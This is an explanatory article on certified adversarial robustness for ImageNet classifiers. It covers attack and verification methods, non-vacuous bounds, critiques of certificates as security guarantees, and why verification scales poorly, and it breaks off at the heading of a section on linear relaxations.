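# Certified robustness to adversarial examples on ImageNet: downscaled tasks, the first non-vacuous bounds and later progress

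## Adversarial examples, attacks and certificates

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research that seeks proofs that slightly altering an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It grew out of work in 2013 describing how an alteration too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate neural network give the wrong label. The usual evidence for a defence against such alterations is a list of attacks that it withstood. A certificate is stronger evidence because it guarantees, for one input, that no alteration up to a stated size changes the prediction. Researchers first obtained certificates on small images with ten possible labels. ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs in computer vision, has proved much harder.

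### ImageNet and its classifiers

In August 2014, the whole of ImageNet held 14,197,122 labelled photographs, sorted into 21,841 concepts. Robustness papers usually use the name for a fixed subset, the basis of the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images. A classifier that gives every validation image the same label is right 0.1% of the time, so a certified accuracy is meaningful only if it is higher than that. Some classes are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog.

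Networks usually take resized or cropped versions of the photographs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family, rescaled each photograph and cut a square of 224×224 pixels from it. With three colour values per pixel, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers, which in robustness work range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually test new methods on two smaller datasets. MNIST consists of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits (784 numbers each), and CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes (3,072 numbers each).

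The network passes this list through a sequence of layers. Most layers multiply the incoming numbers by learned weights, add constants, and apply a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional layer does the same with one small set of weights that it reuses across the picture. The last layer of an ImageNet network outputs 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks also convert the logits to probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged.

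The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. If those logits are 9.1 and 8.4, the margin is 0.7 and the image is correctly classified; a negative margin means an error. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images with a positive margin. The 152-layer ResNet of He and colleagues reached 78.57% on the validation images when they averaged its scores over ten crops of each image.

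### Adversarial examples and their size

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could change a network's prediction arbitrarily with an imperceptible perturbation, provided they searched for it rather than adding random noise. They had expected a good network to be stable under small changes, since a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recall that on ImageNet the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals, and add that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, share the problem. The usual illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks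 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a pair of seemingly identical panda pictures, only one of which the network classifies correctly.

To prove anything about small changes one has to say what small means. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, a list of as many numbers as the image has. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

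- the ℓ∞ norm, max |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δ_i²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The radius ε is the largest perturbation that a claim covers, measured in the norm the claim uses. A radius of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm is a very different claim from a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Moving all 150,528 values of an ImageNet input by 1/255, one step on the scale of an 8-bit image, gives a change with ℓ∞ size 1/255, or about 0.004, and ℓ2 size 1.52. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 size, 1, but the largest possible ℓ∞ size, also 1.

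Neither norm captures what people mean by "looks the same". A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels looks unchanged but usually lies far outside any certified radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the ℓ∞ norm as a natural first choice and left better notions of visual similarity to future work. They also pointed out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can then be right.

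With a norm and a radius in hand, the property to prove is short. A classifier with logits z is robust at an image x of true class y if

z_y(x′) > z_i(x′) for every other class i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the true class keeps the highest logit everywhere within the radius, or equivalently, the smallest margin in that region is positive. On ImageNet, this means the true class's logit must exceed those of 999 other classes on infinitely many altered images. The region includes x itself, so a classifier cannot be robust in this sense at an image it misclassifies.

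### Attacks and adversarial training

A single altered image that breaks the inequality refutes the property. Attacks look for one by following gradients. During training, a loss function measures how badly the network does on an image. Its gradient with respect to the pixels gives, for each value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in that direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

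x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t, y)) )

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Attackers usually repeat the search from several random starting points, called restarts, and keep the result that is worst for the model.

Adversarial training attacks the training images as the network learns and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD as the attack, framed this as a two-level problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has maximised the loss on each image. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a one-step attack reduced the accuracy of a network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%, while an adversarially trained network kept 95.6% accuracy under the same attack.

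That second figure depends on the attacker's effort, though. Against the same adversarially trained network, PGD with 40 steps and one start reduced accuracy to 93.2%, while 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%. Each figure is therefore only an upper limit on the network's robustness, and a better attack might lower it again. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

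*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial perturbation that PGD missed. A network trained to be robust at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 still classified an MNIST "eight" correctly under the worst perturbation that PGD found with 200 steps and 10 restarts. An exhaustive search then found another perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a "two". Gowal and colleagues explained that the set of allowed images is a box and the error was in one of its corners. PGD's steps, followed by clipping, tended to bounce between the edges without reaching that corner, and over a large part of the box the gradient pointed elsewhere.

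One digit in one small network is weak evidence of how often attacks miss adversarial examples, but it proves that they can, since an attack many times longer than the usual 40 steps failed on a vulnerable image. Some defences create the same problem by obscuring the gradients, which defeats gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Later attackers broke several of these defences. Testing every altered image is also impossible. At radius 1/255, each value in an ordinary digital image can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the number of variants of a typical 224×224 image has more than 71,000 digits.

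### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a program that analyzes the whole region within the radius at once. It is sound if it never declares an image robust when the image is not. An unsound verifier offers no more assurance than a failed attack. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer.

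Incomplete verifiers avoid the hard problem of finding the smallest margin exactly. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce within the radius with a simpler set that contains it and is usually larger, then compute the smallest margin over that set. The result is a lower bound on the true smallest margin. If the true smallest margin at an image is 0.4, a lower bound of 0.1 proves the image robust, but a lower bound of −0.2 proves nothing, even though the image is robust. The method of this kind that needs the least computation propagates a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network.

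Complete verifiers often build on incomplete ones. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes the common scheme, branch and bound. The complete verifier splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a given ReLU has a positive or negative input, and runs an incomplete verifier on each while an attack searches for a counterexample. It then splits any undecided cases again. The problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm can increase very rapidly as the network grows.

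In practice, researchers therefore set a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a looser method when time ran out, and counted an image as vulnerable if neither method settled it. For one small MNIST network at radius 0.3, the exact solver ran out of time on 58 of 10,000 test images. Because undecided images count as vulnerable, the reported accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

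These certificates are deterministic, so they always hold if the verifier is sound. A probabilistic certificate has a small stated probability of being false, because the method estimates some quantity from random samples, which may be unrepresentative. This probability comes from the certification procedure and doesn't depend on what an attacker does. If it is 0.1% per image, running the procedure on 1,000 images produces at most one false certificate on average. An image with a valid certificate is safe against every perturbation within the radius.

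### Three accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier has also issued a certificate at the given radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the attacks that someone tried. The quantity of real interest, true robust accuracy, lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

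The left-hand inequality holds because a sound verifier certifies only robust images, though it may miss some. The right-hand one holds because no attack succeeds on a robust image, and the attacks tried may also fail on a vulnerable one. If the certificates are probabilistic, the left-hand inequality has the same small chance of error as they do. Papers often report error rates, which are one minus these accuracies, so the inequalities reverse.

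Gowal and colleagues measured all of this on the 10,000 MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The table shows accuracies, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | none obtained |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.41% | 98.66% | none obtained |
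| Certified (interval bounds) | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |

The true robust accuracy of the network in the last row is between 97.77% and 97.89%. The verifier proved 9,777 images robust and 9,789 withstood PGD, so only twelve are undecided. Certified training, which shapes a network so that a chosen verification method can prove its robustness, reduced this network's clean accuracy by about half a percentage point.

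The adversarially trained network did better under attack and may well be the more robust of the two, but these figures are not enough to tell. The solver proved nothing useful about it within the time limit, so its true robust accuracy could be anything from zero to 98.66%. According to De Palma and colleagues, adversarially trained networks generally hold up well against attacks, but verifiers cannot certify them in any feasible time.

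## When a certified bound is non-vacuous

If a classifier labels every image "goldfish", no perturbation can change its prediction, so its certificates hold at every radius. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is still 0.1%, the share of goldfish among the validation images.

A certified accuracy is non-vacuous if it exceeds the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. This threshold is the share of the largest class. When the classes are balanced, it is one divided by the number of classes: 0.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 0.5% on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet (a smaller dataset made from it) and 10% on the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues put the ImageNet threshold at a verified error rate of 99.9%. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, likewise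 call error bounds above 90% on MNIST vacuous.

A certified bound can be valid but vacuous. If a verifier certifies 25 of the 50,000 validation images (0.05%), all 25 certificates are valid. But a classifier that ignores the image would be certifiably correct on 50, so the result is no evidence that a network can recognise objects and be provably robust at the same time.

### Hard cases

Certified accuracy handles the constant classifier correctly because it counts only correctly classified images. Some other measures are misleading for this classifier, such as the share of images with a certificate, which would be 100% because it includes misclassified images. A subtler problem affects the average certified radius, a common measure for randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it, and a larger majority gives a larger certified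 radius. Researchers average these radii over the test set, counting a misclassified image as zero.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a constant classifier can make this average as large as one likes. Its vote is always unanimous, so only the number of copies, N, limits its radius. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the procedure may fail with probability α, the radius is

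σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This grows without limit as N grows, though very slowly. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a test set with two balanced classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One is constant. The other gets every image right, with 90% of the noisy copies voting for the true class.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
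|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. With 200 copies, certified accuracy at a fixed radius of 0.5 ranks the two sensibly, with the constant classifier at 50% and the other at nearly 100%. The theorem matters little in practice on ImageNet. With the usual 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so a constant classifier that is right on one image in 1,000 has an average radius of 0.0038σ. To average even 1σ, it would need a radius of 1,000σ on the images it gets right, which no feasible number of copies can certify.

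A network may also be robust even if no one can prove it. Raghunathan and colleagues adversarially trained a four-layer MNIST network and tested it on 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The error rate under a PGD attack was 9%. A verifier based on linear programming, which bounds each ReLU separately, certified none of the images. Their own verifier, based on semidefinite programming, also accounts for how the units vary together, and it certified 82%. It took around 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear verifier.

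The same network can have a vacuous bound from one verifier and a useful bound from another, so "vacuous" describes the bound, not the network. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 29.97% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, but they obtained no verified bound for it. It may well be more robust than the network they did obtain a bound for.

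On a small test sample, a classifier can appear to beat chance by luck. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, evaluated a classifier on 1,000 test images and described this as common practice for smoothing, which is slow. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, the number of goldfish is roughly a Poisson variable with mean 1, so a classifier that always predicts goldfish scores 0.2% or more in 26% of samples, 0.3% or more in 8%, and 0.4% or more in 2%. A certified accuracy of 0.2% on such a sample is no evidence of beating chance, and 0.4% is moderate evidence.

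The 0.1% accuracy expected of a constant classifier assumes that nobody chose its label after seeing the sample. The most common class among 1,000 random images typically has five or six members, so a classifier that always predicts that class would score 0.5% or 0.6%. Probabilistic methods also occasionally issue false certificates, which can add an error of similar size. Neither effect matters for a result well above the baseline, such as the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018 on 10,000 downscaled images. They certified 613 images, while a constant classifier would get about ten right on average.

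### What a radius means on a full-size image

Any reasonably accurate classifier has a non-vacuous bound if the radius is small enough, because certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at radius zero. "Non-vacuous" therefore means little without the norm and the radius. The radii in the literature are easier to judge in grey levels, where one grey level is a step of 1/255 in a single colour value.

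Suppose an attacker changes k of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image by m grey levels each. The ℓ2 size of the change is

‖δ‖₂ = √(k · (m/255)²) = m√k / 255.

An ℓ2 radius r therefore allows k = (255r/m)² such changes. At r = 36/255 (about 0.14), a common choice for deterministic ℓ2 certificates, the attacker can change 36² = 1,296 values by one grey level each, or a single value by 36 levels. Those 1,296 values are 0.9% of the image, slightly more than a 20×20-pixel patch in all three colours. At r = 1, the attacker can change 255² = 65,025 values by one level each, which is 43% of the image, or about a 147×147-pixel patch. The attacker could instead shift all three colours of a single pixel by 147 levels each.

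People would notice few of the one-level changes, and ordinary image processing makes larger ones. When software resizes a photograph and rounds the result to whole grey levels, each value moves by up to half a level. If these rounding errors are spread evenly, the whole image moves by about 0.44 in the ℓ2 norm, three times the radius 36/255. Rounding rarely changes a prediction because its direction is effectively random, whereas an attacker chooses the worst direction. The comparison still shows that the certificate covers only a short distance, so it gives users modest protection. Proving robustness at this radius is nevertheless a real achievement for a verifier, because exhaustive testing is impossible even within that distance.

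To compare results in different norms one needs a conversion. For a perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left side holds because the sum of squares is at least the largest square. The right side holds because none of the d squares exceeds the largest, with equality when every value changes by the same amount. The perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius ε form a box whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of √d · ε. An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole box only if it reaches the corners, so its radius must be at least √d · ε. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d.

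For a 224×224 image √d is about 388. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 388/255, or about 1.52. An ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, which is 0.66 of a grey level, and 36/255 guarantees 0.09 of one. The exchange rate depends on the size of the image:

| Image | Colour values | ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
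| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 4.60 grey levels |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 0.43 | 2.30 grey levels |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.66 grey levels |

An ℓ2 radius of 1 offers much less protection per pixel on a full-size photograph than on a CIFAR-10 picture. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is worse still, because an ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 guarantees only an ℓ2 radius of 1/255, enough to change one value by one level. Neither an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 nor an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 implies the other, so comparing one network's certified accuracy at the first radius with another's at the second does not show which network is more robust.

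Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so if the network's input is itself an 8-bit image, an attacker must leave each value alone or move it by at least one level. An ℓ∞ guarantee of 0.66 of a level then covers no altered image, and certified accuracy at that radius measures nothing beyond clean accuracy. The ℓ2 certificate behind it still covers every 8-bit image that differs by one level in at most 65,025 values, but it cannot exclude an attack that moves all 150,528 values by one level.

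Fractions of a level matter when the attacker alters the image before resizing, because averaging neighbouring pixels produces values between the levels. They also matter when the attacker can feed numbers directly to the network.

Chance is also a low bar because certified accuracy is averaged over all classes. On 1,000 balanced classes, a network could reach 5% by certifying every image in 50 classes at the given radius and none in the other 950. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether the certified images are spread across the classes or concentrated in a few easy ones.

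### Generalization bounds are a different claim

"Non-vacuous bound on ImageNet" can also refer to a generalization bound, which limits a classifier's error on unseen images from the same source as the training images and does not involve perturbations. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first such bound for ImageNet that was better than guessing.

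Zhou and colleagues based their bound on compression. Few networks have a short description, so one that does is unlikely to fit 1.2 million training images by coincidence. They removed 67% of the parameters of MobileNet, a small network, and stored the rest at lower precision, reducing its effective size to 350 KiB. That size and the network's 65% accuracy on the training images together guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its error on new images is below 96.5%. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the bound to 94.1% with a different network, compressed to 46.3 KB.

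These numbers look similar to the 93.87% verified error (6.13% certified accuracy), but they serve a different purpose. The pruned MobileNet got about 60% of the validation images right, so its real error was clearly near 40%, and Zhou and colleagues did not need the bound to estimate it. They offered the bound as evidence that compressibility helps to explain why large networks work on new data. Nobody can measure robust accuracy as directly as ordinary accuracy, and the certified figure is often the only lower limit available.

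Generalization bounds and certified accuracy also rest on different assumptions. A generalization bound is a theorem about untested images, and its 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the training set. Certified accuracy is a measured share of a particular test set, and each certificate holds for its own image regardless of where that image came from. Extending the share to new images requires assuming, as with clean accuracy, that the test images are a fair sample. It also introduces a margin of error, which for 613 certified images in 10,000 is about half a percentage point either way.

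### The argument that certificates do not yet give security

A certified accuracy far above chance may still be of little use to someone who deploys the classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. They rely on several independent premises, some stronger than others.

A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but it does not show whether the input itself is clean. If the input is already an adversarial example, the certified label is wrong. Researchers avoid this problem in papers because they know the true labels of their test images, but a deployed system does not have those labels. Cullen and colleagues describe a smoothed classifier that predicts one class everywhere with an expected vote of 0.75. It certifies every input and is usually wrong. *Breaking certified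 defenses* (2020) demonstrated something similar in practice, using large perturbations to produce wrong labels with "spoofed" certificates.

The reply is that distance is symmetric. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image received has a certificate of radius ε or more, then the original lies inside the certified region and any attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction stays constant against such an attacker. The classifier may still have been wrong about the original, but that is a matter of ordinary accuracy. The spoofed certificates do not contradict this, because they require perturbations larger than the radius. The premise still applies when a deployer cannot say how far an attacker will go.

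The premise that publishing certificates helps attackers draws on an attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). No adversarial example exists within the certified radius, so the attacker can skip that region and search outside it. Once found, an adversarial example usually has a certificate of its own, so the attacker can move it back towards the original image by up to its certified radius and keep the wrong label. This makes the perturbation smaller and harder to detect.

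On ImageNet, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, the new attack's median successful perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 1.14 and took 4.5 seconds to find, compared with 2.05 and 51 seconds for PGD. But the new attack succeeded on 63% of images and PGD on 82%, so the medians cover different images and overstate the new attack's advantage. Successful perturbations exceeded each image's certified radius by 127% for the new attack and 211% for PGD.

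All these perturbations lie outside the certified region, and the 2023 paper stresses that the attack does not compromise any individual certificate. Its attacker can also compute gradients and knows the noise level. Anyone with that access can calculate the certificates themselves, so publishing them mainly helps attackers who see only the model's answers. Cullen and colleagues suggest releasing the label but withholding both the certificate and the vote shares, from which an attacker could reconstruct the certificate. This leaves the guarantee intact, although a determined attacker could still train a substitute model.

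Attackers may also use a different norm from the one the certificate covers. For an ℓp certificate of radius r, the position paper proves that ℓq attacks may exist beyond

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

With p = 2 and q = ∞ this is r/√d, the conversion derived above. On full-size ImageNet images, the conversion divides the radius by 388, and the ℓ∞ radii that smoothing can certify shrink as images grow. A deployer who fears ℓ∞ attacks therefore gains little by demanding a larger ℓ2 radius or certifying in ℓ∞ directly, even though the conversion loss is known in advance. For rotations and shifts, which Cullen and colleagues also mention, no choice of radius in these norms is adequate. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that many successful attacks are clearly visible and have no well-defined mathematical model. They hoped that work on norm-bounded changes would provide building blocks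 for harder cases.

Even in the right norm, current radii are often too small to rule out changes that nobody would see, as the grey-level figures show. The radius is only a lower bound, however, and the nearest adversarial example may be much farther away. The ImageNet attacks just described typically found adversarial examples at more than twice the certified distance. But that is evidence about only two attacks, and a user who relies on it is again trusting tests against specific attacks.

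Cullen and colleagues also doubt that the standard tests are informative for users. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not resemble a user's data, and papers rarely compare the computing resources that different methods need. Smoothing runs the network many times, but the runs can be done in parallel. Interval methods need a single pass, but training for them takes substantial time and memory. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, controls for hardware and running time but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Users can supply some of the missing evidence themselves. Measuring certified accuracy requires only a labelled test set, so a hospital could measure it on its own scans.

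A proof about a network also gives no protection if the code is wrong. Computers round the sum when they add noise to a pixel value, and the rounding can leave a trace of the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects these traces. They regrouped CIFAR-10 into two classes and used 1,000 test images. Standard smoothing certified the classifier on all of them at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

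They also fixed the flaw with a version of smoothing for 8-bit images that remains sound under rounding and takes almost no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound certificates differed little from the usual ones. A dishonest vendor could exploit the flaw, but they found no sign that it had inflated honest results. They expect rounding errors to stay very small for Lipschitz networks, and they note that verifiers based on bounding can also account for rounding.

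The last premise is Cullen and colleagues' fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, turning certificates into "security theater". They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think complacency is likely to outweigh the gain. The user studies they cite concern differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where explaining the mechanism clearly could increase users' confidence. Whether buyers of certified classifiers would become careless is still an open empirical question. In the meantime, stating the norm, the radius and the test data beside every certified accuracy would reduce the risk.

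## Why verification gets harder as networks and images grow

A verifier can compute the smallest margin within the radius exactly on a small network, but this usually takes too long on an ImageNet classifier. Incomplete verifiers instead compute lower bounds on the margin, which tend to loosen as the network gets deeper and wider.

### Exact verification and undecided units

A ReLU whose input t is positive throughout the region outputs t unchanged, and one whose input is negative throughout outputs zero. In both cases the unit is linear on the region. A unit is undecided if t can take both signs. If a network has no undecided units, the whole network is linear on the region, and moving each pixel as far as the region allows in the direction that lowers the margin gives the smallest margin.

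Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output, the first unit minus the second, is treated as a margin. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 around the input (0.4, 0.3), x₁ lies between 0.25 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.45. The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, but x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so the second unit is active for some inputs in this region and inactive for others.

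Branch and bound splits the problem on that unit:

- if x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3;
- if x₁ − x₂ is negative, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4.

The smallest margin is therefore 0.3, and the input is robust. One undecided unit gave two cases, and k undecided units can give 2^k, which is about a billion for 30 units and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A verifier rarely has to check them all, because a positive lower bound on the margin of a partly split problem also holds for every case that further splitting would produce. The method works as long as a few splits are enough to give good bounds.

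Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice in algebra. For an undecided unit whose input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the program includes the output y and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = t, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The rest of the problem is linear. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound. If the bound is not good enough, the solver fixes the variables at 0 or 1, a few at a time. Gowal and colleagues call the number of these variables the critical bottleneck, and describe a method by Xiao and colleagues that trains networks to have fewer undecided units.

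Exact verification is NP-hard, a result De Palma and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). An exact verifier that was always fast could therefore be used to solve many famously hard problems quickly, including whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that tests verifiers by turning such formulas into networks with one hidden layer.

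Each true-or-false variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false" can become the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more units per variable detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that no input passes all of these checks is the same as proving that the formula has no solution.

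NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many instances are easy. In 2026 four verifiers solved all 100 formulas in this benchmark, which had up to 100 variables each. Verifiers have also improved on the networks of ACAS Xu, a system for preventing aircraft collisions. These networks have five inputs and 300 hidden units. Early verification runs on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

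VGG-16, a widely studied ImageNet network from 2014, has about 13.6 million ReLUs. If only 1% of them are undecided for an image, that leaves 136,000 binary choices to resolve. The number of ReLUs grows with image size because a convolutional layer produces a set of outputs for every position in the image. The same layer has 49 times as many units on a 224×224 image as on a 32×32 one.

Splitting the input ranges instead of the ReLUs works only when there are few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but halving the ranges of 150,528 colour values gives 2^150,528. According to De Palma and colleagues, verifiers usually split ReLUs when the input has many dimensions.

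The way a network is written also matters. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided units. One such rewriting uses the identity

t = ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t) + c.

If c lies within the range of t, both new units are undecided, even when the original unit was not. The network still gives the same answer on every image, so its true robustness is unchanged, but verification takes more work.

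Exact verification can be difficult even on small networks trained to make it easier. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of the 2026 competition, ran the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, on six seven-layer networks trained with De Palma and colleagues' method. He allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
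|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the wider network had higher clean accuracy than the standard network but lower certified accuracy, and more than twice as many timeouts. It may still be more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the standard network. Widening had almost no effect on timeouts at radius 8/255, so size alone does not determine the difficulty. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took nearly 35 days of machine time.

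### Interval bounds and lost correlations

Interval arithmetic avoids splitting altogether and passes only a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, the convenient description of an interval is its centre μ and half-width r:

μ → Wμ + b, r → |W|r.

Here |W| is the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight reverses an interval but doesn't make it any narrower, so the signs must not cancel. For a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, the new limits are the function's values at the old ones:

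[l, u] → [h(l), h(u)].

The first rule takes two matrix multiplications, whereas working with the limits directly would take four. Gowal and colleagues point out that the whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

This reduces precision. For the same small network at the input (0.6, 0.2), again with radius 0.15, both hidden units now have positive inputs throughout the region, so the ReLUs change nothing.

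| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval limits | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.15 | [0.45, 0.75] | [0.45, 0.75] |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.15 | [0.05, 0.35] | [0.05, 0.35] |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | [0.5, 1.1] | [0.5, 1.1] |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | [0.1, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.7] |
| Output | 0.4 | 0.6 | [−0.2, 1.0] | [0.1, 0.7] |

The output equals 2x₂, so it stays between 0.1 and 0.7 and its sign is robust. The interval calculation cannot prove this because its lower bound is −0.2. To reach −0.2, the sum would have to be 0.5 while the difference was 0.7, which would require x₁ to be both 0.45 and 0.75. Each hidden unit's interval is exact on its own, but the calculation does not account for both units depending on the same x₁.

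This loss compounds with depth. Suppose a longer network repeats the same sum-and-difference layer, with added constants that keep every ReLU input positive. Two such layers in a row double each input, so the true range doubles. The interval half-width doubles at each layer, so it quadruples after two. The bound therefore becomes twice as loose with every pair of layers, and after 20 layers it is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

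Wider layers loosen interval bounds further. With 64 units per layer and weights of +1 and −1 in a suitable pattern, every pair of layers makes the bound 64 times as loose. These examples are constructed. Real weights are less regular, and ReLUs remove some of the excess by cutting off the negative part of an interval. But the examples explain why interval bounds are usually useless on deep networks with ordinary training, where nothing discourages large weights of opposite sign. Training with interval bounds can push a network towards weights that loosen the bounds only slightly.

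### Linear relaxations and their memory cost

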